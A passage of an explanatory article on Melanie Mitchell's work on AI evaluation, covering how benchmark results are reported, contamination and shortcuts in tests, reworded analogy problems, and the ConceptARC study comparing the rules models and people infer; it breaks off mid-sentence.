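# Melanie Mitchell on how AI is evaluated and what general intelligence means

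## How AI test results are reported, and the 2023 proposal to change it

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist and a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico. She came to artificial intelligence as a doctoral student in the 1980s, working with Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. They worked on Copycat, a program that solves analogy puzzles made of letter strings, such as "If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?" Even these simple-looking puzzles require some grasp of ideas such as "successor" and "last", and the ability to apply them to new strings. In much of her later writing on AI testing, Mitchell asks whether a system grasps such ideas or has only produced a right answer.

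Most of that testing now concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM learns to predict what comes next from very large amounts of text, and its developers then train it further to answer requests. Researchers usually test an LLM on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items. Each item, or instance, might be an exam question, an image or a programming task. A person or a program scores the system's output on every instance, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the researchers average the scores. If a system answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, they publish 85%. A number that summarises many instances in this way is called an aggregate metric. The 1,000 separate outputs and scores are the instance-level results, which readers seldom see.

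In April 2023 the journal *Science* published a proposal to change how AI test results are reported. Ryan Burnell of the University of Cambridge led it, and Mitchell is one of its sixteen authors. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) argues that aggregate metrics make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation, and that researchers rarely release the instance-level results others would need to find out.

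For the second complaint, they cite a 2018 analysis by Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo, which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. That figure is older than ChatGPT and describes academic papers, so it is a poor guide to what companies do. Outsiders can in principle rerun a test, but doing so now takes more money and computing. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single run of HELM, a large collection of language-model tests from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors for the open ones, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the testers use their models free. Older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours.

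### One classifier, many accuracies

Burnell and colleagues' main example is a system that sorted photographs of faces into male and female with 90% accuracy. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru broke the result down by gender and skin tone and found that the system misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

A little arithmetic shows how much the 90% depends on who is in the test. Suppose, as a simplification, that the test contains only those two groups, and let p be the share of darker-skinned women. Then

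accuracy = 1 − [0.345p + 0.008(1 − p)]

The same classifier's accuracy varies with p, the share of darker-skinned women in the test. It is 99.2% at p = 0, about 90% at p = 0.27, about 82% at p = 0.5, and 65.5% at p = 1. Accuracy falls by roughly 3.4 points for every ten percentage points added to p. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test made up entirely of light-skinned faces, which would raise accuracy sharply without changing the system's ability.

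A buyer who saw only the overall score of 90% could not work out the error rate for each group, because a different classifier that erred on 10% of every group would have the same score.

Collections of many tests add another problem, because someone has to decide how much each task counts. BIG-bench, a benchmark for language models, has over 200 tasks, and a simple average gives a task about sports the same weight as one about causal reasoning. In an average of 200 tasks, a model that improves by 20 points on the causal reasoning task gains a tenth of a point overall. Burnell and colleagues object that researchers seldom explain or even think about such choices, though the conclusions depend on them.

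### What a breakdown can show

Some failures are visible only in individual cases. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system for breast-cancer screening that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had caught. The developers could not easily explain these misses. Given such cases, patients are probably safer if both the system and a radiologist look at the scan, though someone who saw only the average might replace the radiologists. Instance-level results also help researchers detect when a system gets right answers by relying on a shortcut, an unintended pattern in the test items.

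The evidence for another of their examples is thinner than their account suggests. They write that systems did much worse on spatial puzzles about "boundary" than on puzzles about "top" or "bottom", and suggest that boundary is harder to learn. This comes from an earlier study, Odouard and Mitchell's *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022), which tested one program, the runner-up in a competition on ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus). ARC is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Odouard and Mitchell picked puzzles the program had solved and wrote new ones around the same concept. If the program had solved "take the colour of the topmost stripe", for instance, they would ask it to pick out the topmost object.

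With three guesses at each puzzle, the program solved 4 of 14 top-and-bottom variations (29%) and 1 of 12 boundary variations (8%). If the five successes had been distributed at random among the 26 puzzles, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would appear about one time in five. Odouard and Mitchell offer the numbers only to illustrate their method. Mitchell's group later built a much larger set, ConceptARC, which has 480 tasks, 30 for each concept, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

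The more important half of the 2022 study used RAVEN, a set of puzzles modelled on an IQ test, in which the solver picks the missing figure in a three-by-three grid of shapes. Odouard and Mitchell trained two neural networks, MRNet and SCL, on 30,000 of these puzzles and then wrote 290 new ones by hand, based on two concepts from the training puzzles.

| Network | Standard test (10,000 puzzles) | "Sameness" variations (210) | "Progression" variations (80) |
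|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

Drops of 20 points or more on this many puzzles are unlikely to be luck. The new puzzles could still have been harder, since Odouard and Mitchell believed people would find them easy but had not yet tested this on people. The table does show that SCL's 89% on the standard test poorly predicted how it would do on other puzzles about the same concepts.

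### The four guidelines and what they cost

Burnell and colleagues make four recommendations. Researchers should break results down by the features of test items that they know or expect to affect performance, and should explain how they calculated any average. Benchmark designers should test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically and label each test item with them. Researchers should release everything they recorded for each system on each item, such as success or failure, response time and the trace of what the system did. They should also release the items, with labels and annotations, so that other people can run analyses nobody thought of at the time.

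"Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI" acknowledges that its proposals take work. Someone has to annotate every instance, and deciding which features to annotate takes expertise and sometimes new theory. Breakdowns take up space in publications, though supplementary files can hold them. Dividing a test into groups leaves fewer items in each, and with enough small groups, some will differ by chance, as the boundary puzzles show. The paper recommends the usual statistical remedies: large and varied test sets, features chosen in advance, and corrections for making many comparisons. Privacy prevents some results from being released, although the paper notes that psychology and medicine have made progress despite worse privacy problems.

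They do not mention a drawback of publishing test items that matters a good deal for language models. Items released on the internet can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. Researchers can follow the third guideline and avoid this problem if they publish scores and item labels but withhold the wording of the questions. Following the fourth guideline strictly would still create the problem.

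Researchers may not comply, because they get little credit for cleaning and documenting old results, and many fear that others will find flaws in their systems or beat them to a publication. Burnell and colleagues suggest that journals and conferences change their reporting rules, that funders make releasing results a condition of grants, and that released results carry an identifier so that later users can cite them. These measures would not bind a company that announces a model in a press release. Mitchell acknowledged this to the Santa Fe Institute when the paper came out, and raised the possibility of regulatory approval modeled on the tests that the US Food and Drug Administration requires for medical products.

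Even if everyone fully followed the 2023 proposal, a detailed breakdown of a test would still describe only the test. Weidinger and colleagues cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system.

### The case for a single number

Burnell and colleagues grant that averages give information at a glance and make systems easy to compare. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, has worked out a fuller defence. Hardt, the subject of Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". By the textbook, benchmarks should have failed, because statisticians advise keeping a test set private, but AI researchers put theirs online and competed on them for years.

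In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt accepts nearly all the standard criticisms of benchmarks and asks why the field advanced anyway. He answers that models' rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though their scores do not. The classic evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* recounts how Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new ImageNet test sets in 2019 and found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, while the order of the models stayed almost exactly the same. Hardt adds a more extreme case, ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. Its makers trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

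This argument is a good one for developers, who mostly need to know which of two designs is better. It is much less useful to a hospital that wants to know what a system will miss, which was Burnell and colleagues' concern.

Hardt also thinks the argument is weaker for language models than it was for image classifiers. Developers train language models on different and often unknown data, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. The benchmarks also now combine many tasks, which makes rankings unstable, a problem known from voting theory. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by the share of rivals they beat, averaged over five tasks. Model A beats model B on three tasks and loses on two, so A leads by 60% to 40%. Now add a weak model C, which comes last on the first three tasks and lands between B and A on the other two. A still scores 60%, because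 it beats both rivals on three tasks and neither on two. B beats one of its two rivals on three tasks and both on two, so it rises to 70% and takes first place, even though neither A nor B has changed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used aggregate in 2026, combines scores in another way. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, merges results from 41 benchmarks into one scale, so that models can be compared across years even after the early tests have become too easy to separate them. Epoch AI borrows the method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and a third number, a, describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability:

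expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models that have taken several benchmarks link the tests, and a computer finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the published scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that researchers can use a series of these values to forecast capabilities, estimate how fast algorithms improve and look for sudden accelerations. Instance-level results would need some aggregation to show any of this.

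Epoch AI states that a value on the index is meaningful only when comparing models, which fits Hardt's view of what benchmarks are good for. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single ordering of difficulty suits both, and it tries four scales instead of the index's one. The index is also calculated from whole-benchmark scores, so it lacks any detail lost in averaging.

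### What became of the proposal

Release of instance-level results does not appear to have become standard practice. Burnell and colleagues could already cite HELM, whose developers published results for every instance. Three years later, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) still argued that such releases, in a common format, "should become a community norm", which suggests that laboratories and conferences had not yet adopted the practice. Commercial announcements often lack more basic information. In September 2026, in a week when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models, Marie (2026) complained in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that companies publish coding scores with very little detail about the prompts, tools and sampling behind them, which makes even the averages hard to compare.

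In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues extended the kind of analysis that the 2023 proposal was meant to make possible by trying to predict whether a given model would succeed on a given item. Four of the proposal's sixteen authors (John Burden, Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Lucy Cheke and José Hernández-Orallo) worked on the paper, but Mitchell and Burnell did not.

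They wrote 18 rubrics for rating test items from 0 to 5 and above, each covering one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, or how unusual the item is. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then applied the rubrics to 16,108 instances from 20 benchmarks. If the ratings are sound, this removes most of the annotation labour that worried the 2023 authors. Five people also rated a sample. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with each other averaged 0.83, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus was 0.86.

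Zhou and colleagues next ran 15 language models on the items and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. This explains results that otherwise look contradictory. A smaller version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, though both count as tests of mathematical reasoning. Its ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5, while a typical GSM8K problem demands about level 2 and the hard olympiad problems reach 4 or 5 on several scales. The model's success rate varied with difficulty, as the face classifier's accuracy varied with skin colour.

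According to the ratings, none of the 20 benchmarks both covered a good range of difficulty in the abilities its makers said it tested and kept other demands low. MedCalcBench was meant to test medical calculation, but scores depended largely on whether a model could scan a patient's notes attentively enough.

To test prediction, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to estimate the chance of success from an item's ratings alone. They measured how often this predictor gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen item that the language model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, as does using the language model's average accuracy, which gives every item the same chance. The predictor scored 0.84 on items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks withheld from its training and 0.75 on entire benchmarks withheld from it. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary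 for general readers, reports that the predictions are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting success for OpenAI's o1, which got 84% of the items right, would have been 84% accurate.

The fall to 0.75 matters most in practice, since a user's own task is more like a new benchmark than a familiar one. The study also covers only text, includes few items at the highest level of demand, and uses models that are old by late-2026 standards. The method also needs a score for every item, which Zhou and colleagues got by running all 15 models themselves.

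## Why a high score can mislead: contamination, reworded questions and shortcuts

A breakdown by item shows which questions a model gets right, but a model can arrive at a right answer in more than one way. In early 2023 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-4, had scored high on the American bar exam, the GRE for graduate school applicants and several Advanced Placement exams. That year two Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said that machines smarter than people might be close. In her *Science* essay *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, Mitchell (2023) granted that such scores would be extraordinary for a human and asked what they meant for a machine.

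A bar exam tests a small part of what a lawyer needs to know. Examiners can draw wider conclusions from the result because they know roughly how people pass. They assume that a candidate cannot have memorised a vast collection of text related to the questions, and that someone who answers correctly can apply the same understanding to new situations. Mitchell argued that neither assumption is yet appropriate for AI systems. GPT-4 is now an old model, but her argument is about what can be inferred from a score, so later results can test it.

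### Contamination and approximate retrieval

Data contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's training data but reported that it had checked for contamination with a method called substring match, which searches the training data for an exact run of characters from a test question. This finds questions copied word for word but can miss reworded ones. If a test question begins "A farmer has 17 sheep and sells 9" and a website has the same problem with "owns" in place of "has", a search for the whole phrase will miss the copy, even though a model trained on that page has in effect been trained on the test question. Searching for shorter runs would catch more copies but would also flag a lot of unrelated text.

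Critics Mitchell cites called OpenAI's check for contamination "superficial and sloppy". They also noticed that GPT-4 did much better on one coding benchmark's problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones. Mitchell took this as a strong sign that the older problems were in the training data. Her inference assumes that the later problems were about as hard as the older ones, and it covers only one benchmark. For OpenAI's other tests, she claimed only a "reasonable possibility" of similar contamination.

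Deleting every copy of the test questions from the training data would still leave a subtler problem, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati named approximate retrieval. Mitchell explains in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, that a model can interpolate an answer from similar questions and answers in its training data without having the general ability the test is meant to assess. This is hard to rule out for any ordinary exam because exam questions resemble one another.

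Open mathematical problems offer a better test, since there is no known answer for the model to have seen. In 2026, an AI system solved the unit distance problem of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), recorded that July, the mathematician Steven Strogatz told Mitchell that the solution joined two parts of mathematics in a way people had not really tried. He reminded her that five years earlier she had said machines could not transfer their brilliance to a new domain.

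Mitchell called the result creative, but she was less sure that "transfer" still means anything for a model trained on nearly all written mathematics. The result reminded her of an early program by Douglas Lenat (Eurisko, she thought) that generated hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas and left a person to pick out the few interesting ones. She wanted to know how many wrong approaches the new system had tried, and how it had recognised the right one.

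Contamination cannot explain the unit distance result. Neither can the strong form of approximate retrieval, in which a model fills in an answer from known answers to similar questions, because no sufficiently similar question had a known answer. The model may still have recombined published techniques over a great many attempts, but mathematicians also build on published techniques, so this weaker form of approximate retrieval doesn't identify a clear defect. A better objection is that one solved problem doesn't show how reliable the model is, because calculating a success rate also requires a count of the problems it failed to solve. The unit distance result also doesn't show that scores on published exams are free of contamination.

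### Rewording the question

A model that understands a question should also be able to answer a slightly different one. A professor at the Wharton business school reported that ChatGPT did well on questions from his final exam. Mitchell took a question on which it had earned an A+ and wrote another that tested the same concept in different words. ChatGPT's answer was incoherent. Microsoft researchers had cited GPT-4's performance on a test of physical reasoning as evidence that it "attains a form of general intelligence", but GPT-4 failed badly on Mitchell's variant of the test. These are two hand-picked cases, and her own essay quotes a warning against drawing conclusions from anecdotes.

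She and Martha Lewis, of the University of Amsterdam, then ran the experiment at scale. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Webb, Holyoak and Lu, had reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on several kinds of analogy problem, including the letter strings that Mitchell had worked on with Copycat. To test that finding, Lewis and Mitchell posed the same kinds of problem in made-up alphabets in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). The logic comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues. A model with a general procedure should do about as well when the conditions change, while a model whose procedure is tailored to familiar conditions should do worse.

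Suppose an alphabet begins x y l k w b. If x y l becomes x y k, what should l k w become? The answer is l k b, because the last letter moves one place forward in this alphabet, from l to k in the example and from w to b here. A solver using the ordinary alphabet would see l move one place back to k and answer l k v. Another might apply the rule "replace the last letter with k" and answer l k k, which is defensible but counts as wrong.

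Lewis and Mitchell made 28 alphabets by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and made others from symbols. They used six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, sorting it or removing a repeated letter. Some problems added one to three complications, such as doubled letters or a reversed order. They gave 263 people recruited online 14 problems each, and gave three OpenAI models the same kinds of problem. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the ordinary and the made-up alphabets.

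| Solver | No complication | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

(Symbol alphabets are missing from the last two columns, and from GPT-3's figure for one complication.)

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger and did worst with symbols. This difference faded on harder problems, where people also did badly.

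A second experiment used grids of digits in which the solver works out the missing entry. On the original version, GPT-4 scored 81.0% and people scored 71.5%. Lewis and Mitchell then moved the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random position. People scored 77.1% and GPT-4 fell to 47.7%, although in a separate check it had located the blank correctly all nine times. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected the performance of either people or GPT-4. GPT-4 could cope with unfamiliar content in this task but relied heavily on the familiar layout.

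### The reply about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the altered alphabets test counting as well as analogy. They argued that solving such a problem requires converting letters to positions by counting, which language models do badly. In the example above, x y l k w b would become 1 2 3 4 5 6. The first change is then from 1 2 3 to 1 2 4, so 3 4 5 becomes 3 4 6, or l k b.

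The researchers tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote programs to find the letters' positions, and it solved the problems about as well as people did. Ordinary GPT-4 got 21.7% right. The code-running version scored 22.5% when told not to use code, so the improvement came from the code. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning helped only somewhat. On this view, GPT-4 failed because it had trouble finding the letters' positions, not because it lacked the ability the problems were meant to test.

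Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the problems require knowing each letter's position in the alphabet. They argue that a solver can see that b follows w without knowing that w is the fifth letter, and that the test was meant to check whether a solver understands "next" in a new order. They add that code helped less on problems that involve sorting or repairing a sequence, and that Webb and colleagues did not try code on alphabets made of symbols.

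Each side has a measurement in its favour. GPT-4 was almost always right when Lewis and Mitchell gave it an altered alphabet and asked which letter followed a given one. When Webb and colleagues gave it two letters and asked how far apart they were, it was right 10.8% of the time. The results are compatible because a solver can know which letter comes after l and still fail to notice that this is the relation involved when l changes to k. The dispute is largely about whether noticing the relation is part of analogy or a supporting skill. But difficulty with counting does not obviously explain why GPT-4 did so much worse when the blank moved, and the reply does not discuss that experiment.

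Mitchell has since worked on a study that included children, *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults five short letter-string problems, then the same problems in Greek letters and in a list of symbols. They ran 55 slightly different versions of the test on each of four models from 2024.

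| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o beat the children easily in the Latin alphabet and lost to them clearly with symbols. Claude 3.5 could name the next and previous items about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogies still got worse, which counts against an explanation based only on those skills. But the researchers capped each answer at ten tokens, or word fragments, so the models couldn't work through the problem in writing before answering.

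### Newer models on altered problems

*Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, 2025) tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, on text versions of the shape puzzles used in IQ tests. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% on a standard set to 17.0% on a modified one, and DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. The modified puzzles were longer, used a wider range of values and simulated uncertain vision, so they were harder as well as less familiar. Without human scores, it is difficult to tell how much of the fall reflects brittleness.

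*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, using 30 well-known riddles and altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred adults showed the reverse, scoring 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. Across both kinds, the models scored 67.9% and the people 65.8%, so the combined score hides the difference.

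Fascendini and colleagues also checked for memorisation. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is unusually direct evidence of the process Mitchell suspected in 2023.

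The weakness varies a great deal between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% over both kinds of riddle and usually recognised when no trick was needed. All nine models answered with their extended reasoning switched off, while the people had no time limit, so the study shows only that 2026 models remain brittle when they answer at once. It is still not known how they would do on altered riddles or made-up alphabets with time to reason.

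### Shortcuts in the test itself

A model can also score well on questions it has never seen in any form if they contain an unintended clue. Mitchell describes a system that classified malignant skin tumours successfully, partly by detecting rulers, which tended to appear in photographs of malignant tumours but not of harmless growths. Another system reached human-level performance on a reasoning benchmark by relying on keywords. For example, answers containing the word "not" were more likely to be correct.

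A weak clue can be worth a good deal. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that "not" appears in exactly one of them on 60% of questions, and that this answer is right 70% of the time. A program that picks the answer with "not", and guesses when the word gives no help, will score

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62%

without reading the questions. Several clues of this kind together could raise the score much further.

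New questions are a good defence against contamination, but if the same people write them in the same way, they will contain the same clues that allow shortcuts. To test for shortcuts, researchers have to remove either the suspected clue or the information needed to answer properly. In the *Quanta* interview, Mitchell gave an example of the second method, without naming the study. An AI system answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers very well, but when someone removed the diagrams, it could still answer the same questions, evidently from their wording alone.

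Lewis and Mitchell used the first method on a set of 18 story analogies, in which the solver decides which of two stories has the same causal structure as an original story. They noticed that the correct story often followed the original sentence by sentence. When they paraphrased it to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. People seem to have used the resemblance too, and 18 stories are too few to show that GPT-4 depended on it more. Changing the order of the answers showed a clearer difference between GPT-4 and people. GPT-4 was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first and on 13 when it came second, while people scored 78% either way.

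### The dispute over theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to understand other people's beliefs and motives. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief tasks, in which a character believes something the child knows is untrue. In one version for language models, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside, reads the label, and the model is asked what she believes is in the bag. GPT-4 correctly answered "chocolate", and it solved nearly all of the 40 such tasks in a paper that Mitchell discusses. The paper's author concluded that GPT-4 had developed a sophisticated theory of mind.

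The popcorn question has an easy shortcut, which is to repeat the label. A control could make the bag transparent. Sam would then see the popcorn, but a system using the shortcut would still answer "chocolate". A second group of researchers ran systematic, controlled experiments on the original tests and concluded that GPT-4 and other models relied on "shallow heuristics" rather than a robust theory of mind. Mitchell presents their study as a good example of how to test such claims. Webb and colleagues' objection about counting could apply here too. A model might fail the transparent-bag question because it doesn't infer that Sam can see inside, not because it doesn't understand beliefs.

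More recent work suggests that the answer depends on how a model was trained. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) compares two ways of training models on theory-of-mind stories. Supervised fine-tuning gives a model examples with the answers supplied, while reinforcement fine-tuning rewards it for producing correct answers itself. The researchers then made small changes to the stories that flipped the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". In two comparisons, accuracy fell by 17.1% and 14.1% after supervised training, but by only 7.9% and 4.7% after reinforcement training. Most of the remaining errors after reinforcement training came from edits that had left the right answer ambiguous. The result shows that a model trained specifically on such stories can learn to follow what a character wants or believes with much less reliance on surface clues. It does not show whether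 GPT-4 did so in 2023, or how far today's general-purpose models do.

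## Testing how an answer was reached: six principles and the ConceptARC study

Rewording a question can show that a model's method is fragile, but it doesn't show what the method is. Psychologists have the same difficulty with babies and animals, which cannot explain how they solved a problem. Mitchell argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that AI researchers should borrow the methods psychologists use. Her six principles build on proposals by the developmental psychologist Michael Frank and others:

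1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in babies, animals and machines.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments to test other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to see whether an ability is robust and general.
4. Ask what mechanism produced the result.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Study the errors, and value negative results.

Performance is what a system scores on a test, and competence is the ability the test is meant to measure. A system can score well without the ability, or have the ability and fail for an unrelated reason. The psychologist Jean Piaget found that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not know hidden objects still exist. Many later psychologists think that babies this young do know this, but forget about the toy or cannot coordinate the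 movements needed to reach it.

A related term is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the general ability its designers had in mind. Mitchell thinks most AI benchmarks lack it, because their scores poorly predict what a system can do in the real world.

Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s, is her main example of why control experiments matter. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could also answer when the trainer was away. This ruled out only cheating by the trainer, but a study in 1904 concluded that Hans's abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questioners who did not know the answer, and Hans failed, although this should make no difference to a horse that can add. Hans also failed when he could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded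 in 1907 that Hans stopped tapping when he saw small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression.

Some findings about babies have gone through several rounds of such testing. In 2007, researchers reported that babies as young as six months preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes. When it bounced in both kinds of scene, the preference disappeared. The first group's lead author replied in 2015 that the babies might not have been able to tell what the climber's goal was in the new scenes. In 2024, 37 laboratories jointly repeated the experiment and found no significant preference. Mitchell complains that AI researchers rarely challenge each other's results like this, partly because reviewers for AI conferences dismiss such work as "incremental".

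### The ConceptARC study

François Chollet created ARC in 2019 and built it around concepts he considers close to innate in people, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He proposed it as a fair way to compare general intelligence in humans and AI systems. The best entry in the 2024 ARC competition scored about 54%. Soon afterwards, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 88% on a different set of 100 puzzles.

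*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such models find the concepts that the designers intended. The team, whose senior member is Mitchell, tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, which cover 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". In the text version, each grid was a table of numbers, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. In the image version, the models saw the coloured grids. In some runs they could write and run Python code. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as pictures.

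Each solver had to produce the output grid and state the rule behind it. Members of the team then classified the rules. An intended rule captures the designers' concept. An unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on a different pattern, and an incorrect rule does not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects from each grid. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude's rule was much the same. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fits the examples, so it counts as unintended, but it gave the wrong output for the test grid. If the top and bottom objects are the two smallest in every example, Gemini's rule and the intended one give the same results until a grid has a small object in the middle. o3 proposed removing all the smallest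 objects, which did not fit even the examples.

An unintended rule can also produce the right answer. Another puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often and return the second smallest of these. For the row blue, red, green (coded as 1, 2, 3), this gives red, the middle colour. If the first two cells are swapped, the middle colour is blue, but Claude's rule still gives red. Anyone who checked only the output grid would give Claude full credit for the first row.

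The table shows the results with Python available. The figures for intended rules cover all 480 puzzles, including those where the grid was wrong.

| Solver and input | Right grid | Stated the intended rule | Right grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57% | 27% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 46% | 28% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 57% | 19% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 30% |
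| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 21% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 39% |
| People, images | 73.0% | at least 54% | 7% |

(The last column rests on about 30 right grids each for Gemini and Claude with images.)

Without Python, o3 did slightly better on text, at 77.1%. Its accuracy had reached the human level, but about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the text version overestimates how well the models grasp the intended concepts.

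Accuracy also exaggerates the difference between o3 and Claude. Their rules matched the intended ones about equally often, although o3 produced the correct grid on 20 percentage points more of the puzzles. If Claude's correct grids in the wrong format had been accepted, its score on text inputs without Python would have risen from 60.2% to 72.5%.

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place, so their accuracy understated their ability to find the rule. Poor vision probably also made the rules harder to find, since o3 stated the intended rule on 57% of text puzzles but only 40% of image puzzles.

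A breakdown by concept, of the kind recommended in the 2023 reporting proposal, shows other differences. On text puzzles about counting, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%. On "clean up" puzzles, which require removing stray cells and reproducing the rest of the grid, o3 scored 46.7% and people scored 89%.

### How far the human–AI difference holds up

The figure of 7% for people leaves out a lot of missing information. The earlier study collected rules only for right answers, and the team could not classify 18.8% of those, because they were unclear or did not answer the question. If every one of these was in fact unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be

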